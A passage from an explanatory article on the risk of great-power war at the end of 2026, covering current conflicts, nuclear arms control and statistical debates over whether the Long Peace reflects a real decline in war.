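# How likely a great-power war is in the coming years, and what it would mean for transformative technology

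## What counts as a great-power war, and where the great powers stand at the end of 2026

In a great-power war, the armed forces of two or more of the world's most powerful states fight each other directly. The two World Wars are the best-known cases. No such war has happened since 1945, or since 1953 for those who count China's part in the Korean War, and historians call this period the Long Peace. They disagree about what has caused it and how long it will last. The question has become more pressing in the 2020s because Russia is fighting in Ukraine, relations between the United States and China have worsened, and both the United States and China are spending heavily on artificial intelligence that could change the balance of power between them.

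### Great powers and the wars between them

A great power is a state with the military and economic reach to act far beyond its own region. Today the term usually covers the United States, China and Russia, and some writers add India. Britain and France still have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but writers usually exclude them because their reach has shrunk.

A great-power war is direct, sustained fighting between at least two great powers. Most scholars also require at least 1,000 battle deaths, an arbitrary threshold that comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816. In a limited clash, great powers' forces use violence against each other but stop before reaching that threshold. In a proxy war, a great power arms, pays or advises someone else who is fighting its rival, and keeps its own troops out. A world war is a great-power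 war that draws in most of the great powers and spreads over several fronts. The last one killed about 66 million people, according to *Great power conflict*, a long survey of the subject by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice.

Two incidents on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, illustrate the lower boundary, which separates a near miss from a limited clash. In the near miss, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it, but the two groups never met. In the limited clash, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

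The Korean War was large enough to count as a great-power war, but it is disputed whether China was a great power at the time. Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950 and fought American forces until the armistice of July 1953. More than 33,000 Americans died in battle, and China's official count of its own dead is above 180,000. In 1950 the People's Republic was one year old, poor, and without nuclear weapons. It also lacked China's seat on the Security Council, which the government on Taiwan held until 1971. The Correlates of War project nonetheless lists China as a major power from 1950, and its army's success in pushing the Americans out of North Korea supports that classification. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American pilots in Korea, but the Soviet Union lost about 300 men there, so the Soviet-American part of the war, taken alone, was a limited clash.

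The length of the peace therefore depends on the definition.

| What counts | Latest case | Years since, at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any deadly clash, with India on the list | China and India on their border, 2020–21 | about 5 |
| Any deadly clash between the United States, Russia and China | China and the Soviet Union on their border, 1969 | 57 |
| 1,000 battle deaths, with China a great power by 1950 | Korean War, to 1953 | 73 |
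| 1,000 battle deaths, with China not yet a great power | Second World War, to 1945 | 81 |
| Most great powers fighting on several fronts | Second World War, to 1945 | 81 |

Even the first row needs a qualification, because a strict test of "any exchange of fire" would leave out the worst of the China–India clashes, in June 2020, when the soldiers fought with clubs and stones. Counting India as a great power could also bring in the 1962 border war, which killed more than 1,000 people, although few people would call India a great power at that time.

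The definition matters even more for the long-run rate. The political scientist Jack Levy catalogued wars from 1495 to 1975 and found 64 with great powers on both sides, or about 13 a century. He classed only ten as general wars, meaning wars that drew in most of the leading states. That is about two a century, the same rate that 80,000 Hours gives for great-power wars over the past 500 years, so its figure fits very large wars better than it fits every war with 1,000 battle deaths. Forecasts can also be unclear about the definition. 80,000 Hours describes a modern great-power war as "an all-out conflict", but its probability is for "some kind of war between great powers", which is a much easier condition to meet.

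### The terms for technology

Transformative technology is technology that changes economies and the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the chief candidate today is advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI, and it comes mainly from advanced chips in data centres. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories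 and does a growing share of their research. The methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's forces that answers directly to the Supreme Leader, fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region. By 3 March one of its naval commanders had claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's oil passes. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), a chronology from the Chinese state news agency, covers the next six months almost day by day. American aircraft bombed military targets on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, on 13 March. Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E on 3 April. A two-week ceasefire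 began on 8 April, and talks in Islamabad on 11 April ended without an agreement.

The next day President Trump announced a naval blockade of ships entering or leaving the strait, but the blockade that began on 13 April applied only to traffic to and from Iran. ABC News' *From the sea and the air* (2026) explained in the blockade's first week that both warships and aircraft can enforce such a blockade.

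On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that ended the blockade and opened 60 days of negotiation. American forces struck Iran on 26 June, after what Washington called an Iranian drone attack on a merchant ship, and the IRGC fired at American facilities in Kuwait and Bahrain two days later. On 8 July the United States hit 80 Iranian targets, Iran retaliated against American sites in the same two countries, and Trump said the ceasefire "is over". ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) linked the American strikes to Iranian attacks on commercial vessels in the strait. Hilotin's *US blockade of Iran* (2026) reported that the blockade was back by mid-July. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final agreement, and a week later the US Treasury announced new sanctions.

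The blockade was still in force in early December. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported that on 26 November its aircraft fired on the stern of the *Pacific Archer*, a Palau-flagged bulk carrier, and disabled its engines in the Gulf of Oman (Semblen, *US naval blockade of Iran, Iranian response*, a digest of press coverage). On 1 December an IRGC Navy official, Ali Mohammadi, told Iranian media that Iran had "fully operational plans" to counter the blockade and would soon carry them out. *IRGC Navy Official Says Iran Has Operational Plans To Counter US Blockade* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed the threat from Iranian state television; it was published by Antiwar.com, a site that campaigns against American wars. By November the US Department of Defense put the war's military cost to the United States at $48.3 billion. Neither China nor Russia is fighting in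 the war, so it is between a great power and a regional power.

### Ukraine and NATO territory

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In *5 Places World War III Could Break Out in 2027* (5 December 2026), the political scientist Robert Farley saw no clear sign of an end to the war and described both sides as caught in a cycle of escalation. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of one million people killed or wounded. Russia fights with its own army, but for the United States and its European allies it is a proxy war, in which they have supplied Ukraine with weapons, money and intelligence and kept their own troops out of combat.

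The fighting has spilled into the territory of NATO, the alliance that commits the United States to treat an attack on any European member as an attack on all. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO officials concluded that it was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences. On the night of 9–10 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several. On 19 September, Estonia said that three Russian MiG-31 jets had spent twelve minutes in its airspace, which Russia denied. Poland and Estonia each called for formal consultations among the allies. Nobody died in either of the 2025 incidents, so neither counts as even a limited clash.

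### The United States, China and the Shenzhen summit

Relations between the United States and China have worsened over the past decade, and the two countries compete in trade, diplomatic influence and AI. But Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have kept meeting. They agreed to a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, and in May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by a sitting American president since his own in November 2017.

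On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) called the three-way format unprecedented. The 80-minute meeting produced a declaration of four short points, which the Chinese government published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The leaders committed themselves to reform of the United Nations, without saying which reforms, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated a sentence from the Cold War: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never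 be fought".

The text doesn't mention Ukraine, Iran, Taiwan or AI. The leaders did discuss Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula, according to the Chinese summary and Putin's press conference afterwards, and Putin called the discussion unexpectedly open. CBS News wrote in the headline of *Trump, Xi and Putin sit down for a rare 3-way meeting* (2026) that the leaders "appear to achieve little".

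### Nuclear arms control

The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. It then fell steeply, partly through treaties between Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range weapons, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

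Putin had offered to keep respecting the limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months ended in August. By then, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), the two countries had no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

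No treaty now caps the nuclear arsenal of the United States, Russia or China. China has never accepted such a cap. Its arsenal is the smallest of the three but is growing quickly. The US Department of Defense estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

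The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 remains in force and obliges the nuclear states to negotiate towards disarmament, but it sets no numerical limits on their arsenals. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, and in 2026 it became a subject of open dispute. American officials accuse China of setting off a nuclear explosion equal to ten tons of TNT in June 2020, which would breach the treaty's ban on tests of any yield. They also accuse Russia of secret tests. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports quiet talks between Washington and Beijing about the accusation against China. CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it. The five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises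 also met in New York in the week of 5 October, as part of a series of consultations that began in 2010. None of them has published the outcome.

At Shenzhen, the leaders promised only to talk. They set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed their sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five nuclear states repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Xi's published remarks may have been a sign of movement, because they left out China's traditional demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it agrees to arms control with them. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would stop its build-up only in exchange for a cut of 2,000 American weapons, which he called "a hard thing to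 do".

### Three views of the risk and two questions about AI

Scholars and forecasters fall roughly into three camps on the risk of a major war. On the constant-risk view, the yearly chance is about what it was before 1945, and the long peace since then could be luck. On the durable-peace view, lasting changes since 1945, such as nuclear deterrence and the growth of trade, have made a major war much less likely. Others think the coming years are unusually dangerous, whatever the long-run average. Farley, for example, fears that an incident could join the current wars together.

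Advanced AI raises two further questions. The first is whether a great-power war would speed up AI development through military money and urgency, or set it back by wrecking the supply of chips. The second is how AI might change the chance of war, since a government that expects AI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage may prefer to fight before that happens.

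## The case that the risk of major war has not fallen

The constant-risk view assumes that great-power wars still start at their average rate over the past 500 years, about two a century, which gives roughly a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 21% (0.98^77), and the chance of none from 1945 to the end of 2026 is 19%. The Long Peace would therefore have had about a one-in-five chance of happening even if the risk had not changed, so it does not prove that the risk has fallen. The same rate gives about a 10% chance of a great-power war within five years and 18% within ten.

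Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University and the best-known defender of this view, said a peace would have to last 150 years before it counted as evidence of a change in the risk of war. He gave that figure in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, an interview about a paper he presented in 2013. Statisticians usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the risk of a major war is 2% a year, the chance of unbroken peace drops below 5% after 149 years. A peace that began in 1945 would reach that point in 2094.

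### Which wars to count

The rate of two a century is based only on the ten general wars in Levy's catalogue. The full list, reprinted in Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, includes more than a dozen wars that Spain or the Habsburgs fought against the Ottoman Empire, which have little to do with today's rivalries. In *The Long Peace*, Siverson and Ward (2002) instead used a list from the Correlates of War project and found ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides, or roughly one every two decades. Only two wars since 1815 drew in all the major powers and many other states.

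The result depends heavily on which of these counts is used. The table applies the same calculation to each, dating the peace from 1945 for general wars and from 1953 for the broader counts, which include the Korean War.

| Wars counted | Chance per year | Chance of a peace as long as the present one | Chance of a war within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wars since 1815 (about one a century) | 1% | 44% | 10% |
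| General wars since 1495 (about two a century) | 2% | 19% | 18% |
| Wars with major powers on both sides since 1816 (about five a century) | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| All 64 great-power wars, 1495–1975 (about 13 a century) | 13% | under 0.01% | 75% |

On the two broader counts, a peace as long as the one since Korea would hardly ever occur by chance if the risk of war were constant. Levy put the odds of the first 44 years of peace at about 0.5%. So the constant-risk view is plausible for the very largest wars but much less plausible for great-power wars in general.

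Defenders of this view can reply that the smaller wars were dying out long before 1945. Goldstein noted that between 1511 and 1606 only three years passed without a great-power war somewhere, whereas by the nineteenth century most years were peaceful. The wars that remained were far deadlier. Great-power wars killed around 10,000 soldiers a year before 1618, around 100,000 a year at the peaks of fighting over the next two centuries, and around two million a year in the World Wars. Goldstein suggested that the trend may have continued after 1945, with great-power wars becoming even rarer but shorter and worse when they happen, in which case the fall in their number offers little reassurance.

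Siverson and Ward also thought the Long Peace less exceptional than it seems. The First World War began 99 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended, a longer gap than the time since 1945. They compared the post-war decades with 1871 to 1913, when the only war between major powers was the Russo-Japanese War, which they treated as the counterpart of the Korean War. The earlier period had an average of 19.9 pairs of major powers that could have fought each other, compared with 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. By that measure, the earlier peace was more surprising, and it ended in 1914. The comparison assumes that each pair of states has a separate risk of war, which alliances make doubtful.

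### Richardson's model and Clauset's test

Counting only the biggest wars leaves very few cases to study. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found a way to use smaller wars too. He proposed two rules for wars between states, based on the wars of 1820–1945.

The first rule is that wars start at random and at a constant rate, as in a Poisson process. The chance of a new war is therefore the same every year, however long peace has lasted.

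The second rule is that the sizes of wars follow a power law. The probability that a war kills *x* soldiers is proportional to *x* to the power −α, where α is a fixed number greater than 1. This probability falls slowly as *x* grows, so wars far larger than average can't be ignored as they could be under a bell curve. The smaller α is, the more of these wars there are. Together, the two rules imply that a war is equally likely to start in any year, and that every war has the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe.

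In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset tested both rules on the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project records for 1823–2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths were consistent with a power law with α = 1.53. Under that law, wars that exceed a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that exceed ten times that toll.

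Clauset illustrated such a distribution with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law but kept their real average of about 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, around 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line would see long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants no longer existed.

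Clauset then asked whether the Long Peace could be one of those runs. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of them from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the real starting date of each war, gave it a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, and repeated this many times. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the Long Peace, and about 11% contained one as violent as 1914–1939, when ten large wars began.

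The 62% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the quiet stretch could fall anywhere in the 181 years. A stricter test uses only 1940–2003. At the earlier rate, about ten large wars should have started in those 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 5%, on the edge of significance. But most of the contrast comes from including 1914–1939, the bloodiest 26 years in the data, in the earlier rate. Between 1823 and 1913 there were nine large wars in 91 years, or about one every ten years, which isn't far from the rate since 1940.

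Clauset also used the model to forecast a 43% chance of at least one war per century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million soldiers by the project's count. A rough calculation gives around 37%, because with an α of 1.53 a little under 1% of wars should grow that large, and a century brings about 52 wars. Clauset's figure is higher because he averaged over many versions of the curve, some with heavier tails. If the risk is constant, 43% a century is about 0.6% a year, or 5.5% a decade.

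He then extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future, and found that it would take another 100 years to become statistically distinguishable from luck. Even if no large war had started anywhere after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario.

Not every catalogue of wars fits Richardson's first rule. In *On (the Likelihood of) War*, Coulson (2022) used a list of 3,708 conflicts from 1400 to 2000, including civil wars. He found no clear trend, but more years had a burst of new wars than a constant rate would produce. His averages also depended heavily on how he divided the period, ranging from 3.5 new conflicts a year in the 1700s to 8.8 a year between 1850 and 1950. If wars cluster, long quiet periods are even less reassuring, and even with a yearly average of 2%, the risk could be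 several times higher in some decades.

### Braumoeller on how often states fight

Braumoeller set out his full case in *Only the Dead* (2019), a response to the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war and other kinds of violence have declined. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped Pinker was right. He tested three meanings of "the decline of war" and found evidence for only one: states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended.

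A plain count of conflicts is misleading because the opportunities for them have changed. The world has many more states than in 1816, and most are small, weak and far apart. Bolivia and Botswana have never fought, for example, but that isn't evidence that the world has become more peaceful. Braumoeller therefore weighted each pair of states by how likely the two were to have something to fight about, based on distance, shared borders and whether one of them was a great power. For each year, he then counted the clashes in which both sides used force and divided by the number of relevant pairs.

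By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since the Napoleonic Wars except the two World Wars. The rate then fell, but only to about its late-nineteenth-century level, which was still higher than in the early nineteenth century. *Is War Less Deadly?*, an online chapter that applies a simplified version of Braumoeller's analysis to newer data, also describes recent decades as about as warlike as the historical average.

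Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, agreed that war between states did not decline during the Cold War. He and his colleagues had compiled their own list of wars, which included post-war conflicts missing from the standard data, such as fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between China and Vietnam in the 1980s. But he pointed out that there had been no war between states from 2003 to 2020, except arguably between Russia and Ukraine. The world had not gone 17 years without one since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that run in 2022, and the American war with Iran followed in 2026.

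The early data have a more serious problem. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War project counted a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and high-level diplomatic relations with Britain and France. This leaves 23 states in 1816, all in Europe except the United States and Turkey. Another dataset with looser rules has 135. Europe had just come out of two decades of war and was entering an unusually calm period. Braumoeller was therefore comparing a calm, mostly European group of states in the early nineteenth century with the whole world in the late twentieth. If wars elsewhere were common in the early 1800s, as they probably were, a real decline in war may not show up in the data.

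### How small wars become large ones

Braumoeller found the figures on escalation more frightening than those on how often wars start. *What's preventing the next world war?* (Mershon Center, 2019) summarised his estimates. Once a conflict has passed 1,000 battle deaths, it has about a 50% chance of being as devastating to the countries fighting as the 1990 Iraq War, which killed 20,000 to 35,000 combatants. It has a 2% chance of matching the First World War, and a 1% chance of being worse in this respect than any international war of the past two centuries. If states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13% chance that at least one kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. That is about one such war in every 360.

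Braumoeller's explanation was that leaders hate to lose. At each step, fighting a little longer or harder looks more reasonable than accepting defeat, and the steps add up to a disaster that nobody chose. War can be described in terms of chance even though leaders don't decide at random. Braumoeller compared its outbreak to a faulty drinks machine that works mechanically, but whose mechanism is hidden, so people outside can only work out how often a can comes out.

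In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) measured escalation in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. Deaths were about equally likely to rise or fall. Each further year of fighting carried a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would grow about tenfold or more. Civil wars tended to become less deadly once they had grown very large, but wars between states showed no such tendency.

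The finding conflicts with a common theory that states fight partly because they disagree about who is stronger. On this theory, battle reveals the answer, so fighting should ease as a war goes on. Clauset and colleagues suggested that commitment problems may keep wars going even after both sides know each other's strength.

The researchers also simulated wars between states. Simulated wars that kept their initial intensity never grew as large as the biggest real ones, whereas those that could escalate came close to the historical pattern. This evidence is limited because the data include only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars between states. That was too few to build a model on, so the researchers borrowed the pattern of changes from civil wars. They then had to make the wars start 20 times larger and escalate twice as fast to get a close match. The simulation shows that escalation could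 explain the largest past wars, but other versions of the model also fit.

### Why the worst wars dominate expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number killed in each possible war multiplied by that war's probability, added up over all possible wars. With an α of 1.53, a tenfold increase in size makes a war 3.4 times rarer but ten times deadlier. Wars with between 10 million and 100 million deaths therefore add about three times as much to the expected total as wars with between 1 million and 10 million. The next tenfold range adds about three times as much again, and without an upper limit on the size of wars the total would be infinite.

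The 38 wars between states that the Correlates of War project records after 1945 killed about 93,000 soldiers each on average, or 3.5 million in total. The Second World War alone killed nearly five times as many. Braumoeller's 13% chance of a war with at least 70 million battle deaths works out at more than 9 million expected deaths a century, which is more than all 38 of those wars killed. An average taken over the relatively quiet period since 1945 therefore leaves out most of the danger.

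*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Most were wars between or within states, but the data also include the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Cirillo and Taleb scaled the death tolls up to match today's population. The largest conflicts dominated the data so much that the average death toll appeared to be infinite. It still did in more than 99% of 100,000 trials in which they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

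The average death toll can't be infinite, since no war can kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb built that limit into their calculation. They replaced each death toll *y* with *z* = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)), where *L* is the smallest toll they included and *H* is the world population, 7.2 billion at the time. For ordinary wars *z* is almost the same as *y*, but as *y* approaches *H*, *z* goes to infinity. They could then fit a standard curve for extreme events, which has no upper limit, and convert the results back into real deaths. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, and their estimate of the true average was 36.9 million. With a cut-off of 50,000, their estimate was almost three times the recorded average.

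Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, not adjusted for population, came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. With gaps that irregular, several quiet decades are almost no evidence about the underlying rate. They found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500, but added that the data are not evidence for or against a lasting change.

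All these estimates depend on the shape of the curve beyond the largest war on record, where there are no data to check it. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the known sizes of wars about as well as a power law, and some imply that the very worst outcomes are much rarer. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's list killed more than 19% of the people then alive. Distance and isolation protect some populations even in a world war, so the curve probably bends down somewhere before the death toll reaches the whole population. But nuclear weapons could make possible a death toll that no earlier war could have reached.

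### Weak tests and nuclear-armed rivals

The biggest weakness of the constant-risk case is that its tests could hardly have detected a decline. If the risk of another general war had fallen to zero in 1945, Braumoeller's 150-year rule would still show no significant change until 2094. The failure to find a partial decline is therefore weak evidence that the risk has stayed constant. Clauset accepted part of this point. He wrote that his small sample was probably one reason for the long wait for a significant result, and that a change after 1945 could be real so long as it was not dramatic.

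A review of *Only the Dead* from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, made a similar distinction, finding Braumoeller fairly convincing on how often conflicts start but calling his case that the sizes of wars have not changed "weak and confused". He had fitted separate curves to the wars before and after the Second World War and could not show that they differed, but that does not show that they are alike.

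The absence of a general war from 1945 to 2026 is nearly four times as likely if lasting changes cut the risk by four-fifths as if the risk never fell. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of no such war is 19%, while at 0.4% a year it is 72%. This is moderate evidence for a safer world, though it falls well short of statistical significance. How much it should change anyone's view depends on how plausible such a decline was to begin with. Change-point studies test for a decline more directly, by searching the data for the year in which the rate shifted.

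The other weakness is that most of the data concern smaller wars. Only two of the roughly 50 wars between states in a century were general wars, about 4% of the total, so general wars could stop altogether without visibly changing the overall rate. Clauset himself raised the possibility that peace among the mainly European powers had coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the world total stayed level by accident.

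Governments with nuclear weapons also have unusual reasons to stop a clash before it grows. Clauset and colleagues suggested that the West may have prevented a dramatic escalation by Russia by increasing aid to Ukraine slowly and in steps. A model that draws each year's escalation at random doesn't account for that kind of restraint. The 95 wars in Clauset's earlier test include one between two nuclear-armed states, India and Pakistan in 1999, and none between two nuclear-armed great powers. Using those wars to estimate the risk of a war between the United States and China or Russia therefore means extrapolating from states that almost never had the ability to destroy each other within hours.

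## The case that peace between great powers is durable

People who think the peace is durable disagree about what has kept the great powers from fighting. The political scientist John Mueller credits a change in attitudes to war, and the war scholar Azar Gat credits economic growth. Steven Pinker treats the Long Peace as part of a wider decline in violence. The international relations theorists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis put most weight on nuclear weapons. The disagreement matters for any forecast, because a trade war would weaken a peace based on trade but might not weaken one based on fear of nuclear weapons.

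### Attitudes to war and the profits of peace

Mueller (1989), in *Retreat from Doomsday*, compared war with duelling and slavery, which died out while they still worked because people came to find them repugnant. Until 1914, many people in developed countries described war as noble, healthy and even beautiful. Peace campaigners had begun to challenge that idea in the late nineteenth century, and the First World War made their view the common one. Mueller blamed the Second World War in Europe largely on one man, Hitler. By the 1980s, he argued, war with each other no longer occurred to the French and Germans as an option to weigh up and reject. He called such a war "subrationally unthinkable". His claim covered only wars among developed countries.

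Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, objected that Buddhism and Christianity had condemned war for millennia with no visible effect, so a recent change in attitudes needs its own explanation. He also rejected the common idea that war declined because it became too destructive. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its people in the Peloponnesian War, and Germany lost between a fifth and a third in the Thirty Years' War. Both are larger shares than Germany lost in the two World Wars combined.

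Gat attributes the change to peace becoming more profitable. For most of history total wealth hardly grew, so a state got richer mainly at the expense of others. Industrialisation raised wealth per person 30- to 50-fold. Factories produced goods for sale, often abroad, so a country that ruined its neighbour lost customers. Open trade also let a country buy the products of land it didn't own.

The timing fits fairly well, since wars among industrialising countries fell to about a third of their earlier frequency in the century after 1815. Austria and Prussia, neither of them a democracy, fought a third to a quarter as much as they had in the eighteenth century. By Gat's count, which leaves out the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the three longest periods of peace among the modern great powers are 1815–1854, 1871–1914 and the one since 1945. The first two came before nuclear weapons. The World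 Wars are harder to explain, since industrial countries fought them. Gat blames nationalism, tariffs and closed empires, which led Germany and Japan to seek empires of their own. If he is right, the peace depends on economies staying open.

Røsjø (2018) reports in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that Pinker attributed the wider decline in violence to democracy, trade and information. But Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel pointed out in *After the Hemoclysm* that Pinker's case about war itself rests mostly on the years since 1945. Pinker described ups and downs in Europe before then, with no steady decline. He also accepted that a war with 100 million deaths was "not astronomically unlikely".

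### Searching for the year in which war changed

To run a change-point test, a researcher lists wars by starting date, with the number of soldiers killed in each, and splits the list at some year. The researcher fits one curve to the wars before the split and another to the wars after it, then moves the split to find the year that gives the best fit.

Two curves always fit at least as well as one, even on random numbers, so the method needs a penalty for each extra cut. The usual form chooses the number of cuts *m* and their dates to minimize *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₘ₊₁ + (*m* + 1)β, where each *C* measures how badly a curve fits one stretch of the list and β is the penalty for each stretch. If β is too low, the method finds breaks everywhere, and if it is too high, it finds none.

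Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, tested their method on simulated wars with known breaks before applying it to real ones. They trusted a break most when two different penalty rules both found it. In the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, deaths per war changed in about 1913 and again in about 1946. Across all their analyses of this and a second catalogue, breaks clustered around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and 1990s. The method found no break in wars in which no state took part, which is some reassurance that it doesn't find one in every list of wars. The results point to an exceptionally violent period between about 1910 and 1950. They are weaker evidence that the decades since have been more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

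In January 2018, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort ran a simpler test that allowed only one break. Using the 51 largest wars in the data behind Clauset's test, he estimated in a post for the University of Oslo that the break came on 7 February 1965, early in the American phase of the Vietnam War. The power law's α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. On these estimates, a pre-break war that had passed 7,061 battle deaths had about a 3% chance of growing as large as the Second World War, compared with less than 0.1% for a later war. But only 14 of the wars came after the break, and Hjort's more general checks found no statistically significant change. Even with α at 1.93, wars in each tenfold size range add slightly more to expected deaths than wars in the range below.

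*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and the most likely date for the break moved to 1950. Hjort's post had already shown that ordinary wars killed fewer soldiers after 1945, with the median falling from about 11,800 to 5,300. The date is still uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

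There are plausible explanations for a break in more than one of these years. For 1965, Hjort suggested the movement against the Vietnam War, the first war that millions of people watched on television. For 1950, Spagat and his co-authors pointed to the Korean War. North Korea tried to take the South by force, American-led forces then tried to take the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. Washington and Moscow learned from the war to fight for limited aims, which American planners had hardly considered before. Because both dates can be explained, the explanations are weak evidence for which break is real, or whether there was a single break at all.

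### Counting deaths per head

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, measured each war by its battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. They counted 362 wars from 1816 to 1945 and 212 from 1946 to 2007, including civil wars. For every possible size, they used the share of earlier wars that reached it to calculate how likely it was that so few later wars would do so by chance. Only one earlier war, the Second World War, reached 781 battle deaths per 100,000. If the odds had stayed the same, the chance of no such war among the next 212 would be (361/362)^212, or 56%. For wars at least as large as the First World War, the chance would be 31%.

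None of the comparisons were statistically significant with the break at 1945, but many were with the break at 1950, partly because the change moved the Korean War and the later phase of the Chinese Civil War into the earlier, more violent period. Both wars are among the largest on the list, so the result depends heavily on which year is used.

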